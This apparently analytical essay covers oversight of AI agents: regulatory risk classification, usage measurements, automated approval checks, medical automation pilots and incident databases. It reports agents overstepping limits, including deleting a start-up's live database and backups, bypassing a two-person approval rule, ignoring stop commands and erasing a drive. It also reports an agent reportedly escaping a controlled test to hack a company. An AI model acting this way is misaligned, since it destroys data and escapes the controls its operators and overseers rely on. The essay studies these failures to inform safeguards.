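The approval criteria changed less than the headlines suggest. The June draft already tied approval to high-risk actions, and according to the Greek outlet Infocom, the final October version still links the intensity of oversight to materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft also used the word "trigger", but for switching between forms of oversight when performance changed or a user asked. In the October version, the word refers to the point at which an agent must stop and ask for approval.

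That is still an improvement, because a firm can test a trigger. A rule like "ask before high-risk payments" leaves the agent or its developer to decide what counts as high-risk. If the rule is "ask before paying more than $200, or before paying an account whose details changed this week", separate software can enforce it, and an auditor can check whether the software did. Those figures are invented, and the June draft left the value threshold to each firm.

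The five factors do not include reversibility. A firm might consider it when assessing risk, but a trigger based only on value would treat a $150,000 payment that staff can cancel until morning the same as one that leaves immediately. A firm that follows the guidance would benefit from adding reversibility as a factor, as Singapore's framework does.

Dropping the comparison with employees also seems right. Banks' controls for staff rely on people hesitating when they receive an odd instruction, and an agent may not. DIGIT reports a case study from the final document in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

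An agent's range of actions can also grow after a bank has assessed it. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The June draft suggested monitoring which tools and records an agent uses. If an agent starts to query databases it doesn't need for its task, it may be able to take more actions than the bank assessed.

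### Do classifiers agree?

A classification is useful only if different people would put the same system in the same class. In March 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to use the draft AI Act to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not decide on the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had earlier estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk.

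The study is now mostly of historical interest because lawmakers later changed both the list and the exemptions. Its sample also wasn't representative of all AI systems, and it measured how often one team was unsure, not how often separate teams disagree. Two teams of lawyers could each confidently classify all 106 systems and still disagree on 30. A direct test of disagreement would give several teams the same descriptions and compare their results.

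New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, they have had to publish a bias audit if a tool substantially assists or replaces their judgement. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that they rely on the tool alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs didn't count. Outsiders can't tell which, because employers don't have to explain why they think the law doesn't apply to them.

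Official reviewers can disagree too. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Both reviews covered compliance as a whole, not just classification, so they don't give an error rate for either. But a company trying to work out whether the law covered its own tool would have learned very little from the department's decisions.

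The EU and US schemes are better designed in one respect, because a provider or agency that claims to fall outside the stricter class must record why. Canada goes further by requiring departments to publish their assessment results, so outsiders can compare how two departments scored similar systems. These records let others find inconsistencies in how vague terms are applied, though they don't make the terms more precise.

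Some disagreement will remain even with good guidance. The analysts who graded car brakes had detailed tables to follow and still could not agree on every hazard. But an engineer who is unsure can choose the stricter level at a known cost, while a company that classifies its own product has a financial reason to choose the looser one.

### Powerful agents in unlisted uses

A list of high-risk uses can miss a system that is dangerous because of what it can do. A coding agent that can change or delete a parcel company's live database would not normally be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because its use is not listed in Annex III. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only print a list. These classifications would be reversed if the Act considered only which system could cause more damage in an hour.

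This is partly deliberate, because the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A parcel company that loses its own records has mainly harmed itself, whereas a wrongly rejected job applicant usually has no control over the employer's software and may never find out about the error. Laws on data protection, cybersecurity and liability also apply to agents in unlisted uses.

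The objection is stronger when an agent harms outsiders. CNA links policymakers' recent concern partly to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's technology escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A list of commercial uses would not have covered those agents, because OpenAI was testing them.

One of the Act's two partial answers is to place separate duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used in training. These makers must evaluate their models and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm to the public or the economy. But a model's maker may not know that a parcel company has given an agent the password to its live database.

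The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. A new area requires new legislation, which takes years. When the Commission considers adding a use, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously the system acts and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, which are the factors that matter for agents.

The advantage of a list is that people can check whether the law covers a system. A start-up that wants to sell exam-scoring software can read Annex III before it writes any code and budget for the duties, and a judge can apply the same text to a competitor. If the law covered any AI system "capable of serious harm", every company with a general-purpose agent would need a lawyer to find out whether it was covered, and cautious ones might avoid harmless uses. AppliedAI's results suggest that a list still leaves some doubt, but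 an open-ended test would probably have left more systems unclear than the 40% that were unclear under the list.

A government can combine a list of uses with a general definition, as the US memorandum does. Listed uses are presumed to be covered, and the definition catches uses that nobody thought to list. For agents, a legislator could keep the list and add a few specific powers that bring a system under stricter rules in any field, such as making irreversible payments above a set amount or changing its own permissions. A company that knew what its agent could do could check for these powers almost as easily as it checks a list of uses. Since companies don't always know this, the rule would also have to require them to find out.

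## What do deployed systems show?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its Claude models). Anthropic had Claude rate each call and found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval rule. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

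That 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions. A company whose agents made a million calls a day, with the same share irreversible, would need 16 clerks just to read those calls at the refund clerk's pace of 500 a day.

Counting calls rather than tasks also understates how often an agent's owner faces irreversible actions. If an agent edits 99 files and then emails the customer for each task, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents.

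The study covers one provider, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently. The ratings are uncertain because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. They checked the method on internal data where they could, and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

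Anthropic could only analyse each API call in isolation, so it could miss harmless-looking calls that add up to a leak. It also couldn't tell real actions from tests. One group of calls, in which agents traded cryptocurrency by themselves, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. That risk score looks low, given that the twelve-class scheme for financial agents puts releasing a payment in class 9. It may be a misjudgement, or the trades may have been simulated. Anthropic offers the scores only for comparing actions.

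People were less involved in complicated work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason is that approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

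Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the system, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible for programming, where people can test the result before they release it. But the figures partly compare different people, because users who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have stopped using the product before session 750. Watching works only if a harmful action is slow enough to interrupt or easy enough to undo.

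Six months later, Anthropic published newer figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20% and 40%, which measured something slightly different. When users did see a permission prompt, they approved it 97% of the time. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, though Anthropic suspects that many approve by reflex.

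Users rejected plans more often than single commands, turning down 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People may disagree with plans more often because a plan involves more choices. But the difference is also consistent with people paying more attention to a few meaningful questions than to a long series of small ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on several of its plans so that an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action an agent takes. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In October the company announced that it would extend this default to most of its apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

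For users on the new default, safety depends much less on their attention and much more on what the check misses. It therefore matters whether the check and the agent tend to misjudge the same commands.

### Tools that change things

Independent data suggest that agents' range of actions is growing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 public tools that developers created for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools only read data, some only analyse it, and others change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The last kind, which Stein calls action tools, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months.

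General-purpose tools, which give an agent access to an open environment (such as by letting it control a web browser), made up 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. Like the command line, they are hard to restrict.

Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Stein counts editing a file as an action, even though people can usually undo it. Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes work, although tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

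Downloads are a rough guide to use because they count installations. A tool that an agent calls a thousand times a day may count the same as one it never calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool servers to download figures, and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Downloads are a better guide to action sets, because an installed tool extends what an agent can do even if the agent has never used it.

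### How builders hold their agents back

Many developers let their agents take only a few steps on their own. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

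Limiting the number of steps an agent can take keeps errors from compounding. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, and a hundred steps 37% of the time. But a step limit doesn't restrict how much damage a single step can do, so it works best with limits on the actions themselves.

The interviewed teams limited their agents in several ways. In 16 of the 20 cases, the builders fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the sequence. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates failures in computer systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams kept their agents in a test environment, and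 another built a layer of software between the agent and the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a test environment with strict automated checks.

Another team limited its agent to the permissions of the person using it, but reported that the agent could get around these limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. The agent could then take more actions than its user's permissions suggested.

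Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks either. The builders of fewer than 30 systems answered a question about data, and 69% of those systems retrieved confidential or sensitive information.

These teams seem to have relied on restrictions partly because they couldn't measure reliability well. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers and depended instead on user feedback, trials of competing versions and monitoring. Some could find out only late or indirectly whether an output was right. The insurance team, for example, learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

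The survey is better evidence of how careful builders work than of how common each practice is. With 60 systems, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks and set out to study successful deployments, so teams whose agents had failed were less likely to take part. The answers also date from 2025, before many of the tools and default settings described above were introduced.

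### Screening eyes and renewing prescriptions

Two medical systems show how much a narrow range of actions can help make a task suitable for automation when errors are serious. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or result. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months.

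In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse 819 of them fully. They compared the software's answers with those of an expert centre that used more detailed images:

| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software advises rescreening in a year | 25 | 556 |

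The software caught 87% of the people it should have referred and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. Both results exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had agreed in advance.

It also missed about one case in eight, which would be far too many for a boiler cut-off. The rate is tolerable here because the disease usually develops slowly, a missed patient should be screened again a year later, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not be screened at all. Repeat screening is a limited safeguard, however, because software that missed the signs once may well miss them again in the same eye. The authorisation excludes people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision, for whom a year's delay could be dangerous.

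In a later randomised trial, published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an examination by the software during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% in the second. The trial measured attendance, not accuracy, but a missed examination can also cause harm. A system that can only advise still depends on patients following its advice, and nine of the 25 people with an abnormal result from the software did not go on to see a specialist.

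Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals gives software somewhat more power. A chatbot made by the company Doctronic asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the software is designed to send a renewal, usually for 30, 60 or 90 days, straight to a pharmacy if it finds no problem, and to pass uncertain cases to a clinician.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that AI may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the software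 may not start a new prescription, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan.

Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes the first two of the pilot's three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. Medical Economics and Becker's Hospital Review instead describe the first stage as 250 reviews in each class of drug.

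If doctors reviewed 250 patients in total and found no serious error, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.2% for the overall rate of serious errors. But 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is an average of 1.3 per drug, which provides almost no evidence about any single drug. With 250 reviews in each class, the same limit would apply to every class separately.

The move to the second stage also removes the doctor's chance to stop a renewal in advance. A doctor who finds a mistake in a later review has to reach the patient, who may already have taken the drug.

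In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Without their review, six or seven of every 100 requests would have gone to a pharmacy against a doctor's judgement. After about three months, the state reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". But the doctors work for Doctronic and the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review.

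The state had also received no reports of serious safety incidents by then. That is reassuring about the pilot, in which a licensed practitioner authorised every request, but it is weak evidence about what the software would do alone. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and an outside test had found possible weaknesses when people tried to manipulate the system.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state in March to halt the programme because the drugs can have side effects and interact with one another.

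| | Eye screening | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| What the software may decide | Refer the patient, or advise rescreening in a year | Renew an existing prescription, decline, or pass the case on |
| Likely harm from a missed problem | Treatment starts late | The patient keeps taking an unsuitable drug |
| Next chance to notice | The next screening, or new symptoms | The pharmacist, a later review or the next renewal |
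| Evidence before it acts alone | A trial against an outside expert centre | Reviews by the company's own doctors during the pilot |

Both systems have few outputs, but the renewal system needs stronger evidence because its mistakes can lead a patient to take an unsuitable drug. So far, the evidence for it is weaker. Limiting each renewal to 30 days would help, with little downside. An unsuitable prescription would then last a third as long as a 90-day one before the next set of questions.

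### Nine seconds

A general-purpose coding agent has far more ways to do damage. In 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. It also deleted all the backups stored at the same level. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident on X under the name lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

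According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that was meant for managing web addresses but also allowed its holder to delete live data.

The agent was supposed to work on a test copy, but it could reach a token that controlled the real one. Checking the agent's effective action set, by listing what each available token could do rather than what it was for, would have revealed the problem before the agent started. A token that could only manage web addresses would have made the deletion impossible.

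It would also have been useful to check whether the deletion could be reversed. A backup helps only if it survives the deletion, and one request could remove both the data and the backups. A copy kept with another provider, under a different password, would have limited the damage to a short disruption.

Some other common safeguards would have been little help. The deletion took one step, so a limit of ten steps would not have prevented it, and nobody can count on interrupting an agent within nine seconds. A person asked to approve the request might have stopped it, but only if the approval prompt made clear that the database was live.

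Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. Crane had reason to stress the failings of the two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. But the technical point doesn't depend on his judgement or the agent's, because an engineer can test what a token permits.

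In several other incidents in 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems, so they could take more actions than their testers had declared.

### The runs that nobody reports

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by what went wrong between people and AI systems. They classed 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the system led the work, and 453 as low autonomy. The high-autonomy cases include many in which a particular protection was missing or failed:

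| Incident | Protection that failed |
|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours | The rule that two people must approve such changes, which the agent bypassed with access inherited from an engineer |
| An agent deleted more than 200 emails while its user kept telling it to stop | The stop command, which did not work from the user's phone |
| Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files | The recycle bin, which the command bypassed |
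| An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list | A way to give the member the place back |

Cases like these are useful to anyone designing a similar system because they show that a kind of failure is possible and often how it happened. They can't be used to estimate how likely the failure is, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose the databases hold ten reports of deleted files for one coding agent and two for another. If the first agent completed 10 million tasks and the second 100,000, their rates are one in a million and one in 50,000, so the second is 20 times more likely to delete files per task, despite having fewer reports. For the same reason, the larger number of low-autonomy incidents doesn't mean that low autonomy is more dangerous. Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe what people have documented,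 not how often failures occur.

The reports are also a biased sample of failures. They may over-represent severe cases, consumer products and events that English-language journalists covered. Usually nobody files a report when a backup or an attentive clerk stops the damage. Most recorded failures are therefore ones that safeguards didn't stop, which can make safeguards look useless.

Even the incidents already in the databases are hard to find. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 entries that their search had passed over, they found 23 relevant ones. If that share holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types is probably more complete than the count of incidents.

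Both databases would be more useful if they also recorded how autonomous the system was, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was an approval point and whether anyone could undo the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for organisations to count the tasks their agents attempt, decline, pass to a person or abandon, and the tasks that people later correct or reverse. A company with those numbers could work out its own failure rate, at least for the failures it notices.

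The two kinds of evidence can't currently be combined to give a failure rate. Anthropic knows how many calls it sampled but not how many caused harm, while the incident databases list harms without the number of runs. Dividing the incidents by the calls wouldn't work, because the calls come from one company's models over a few months and the incidents come from many companies' systems over a decade.
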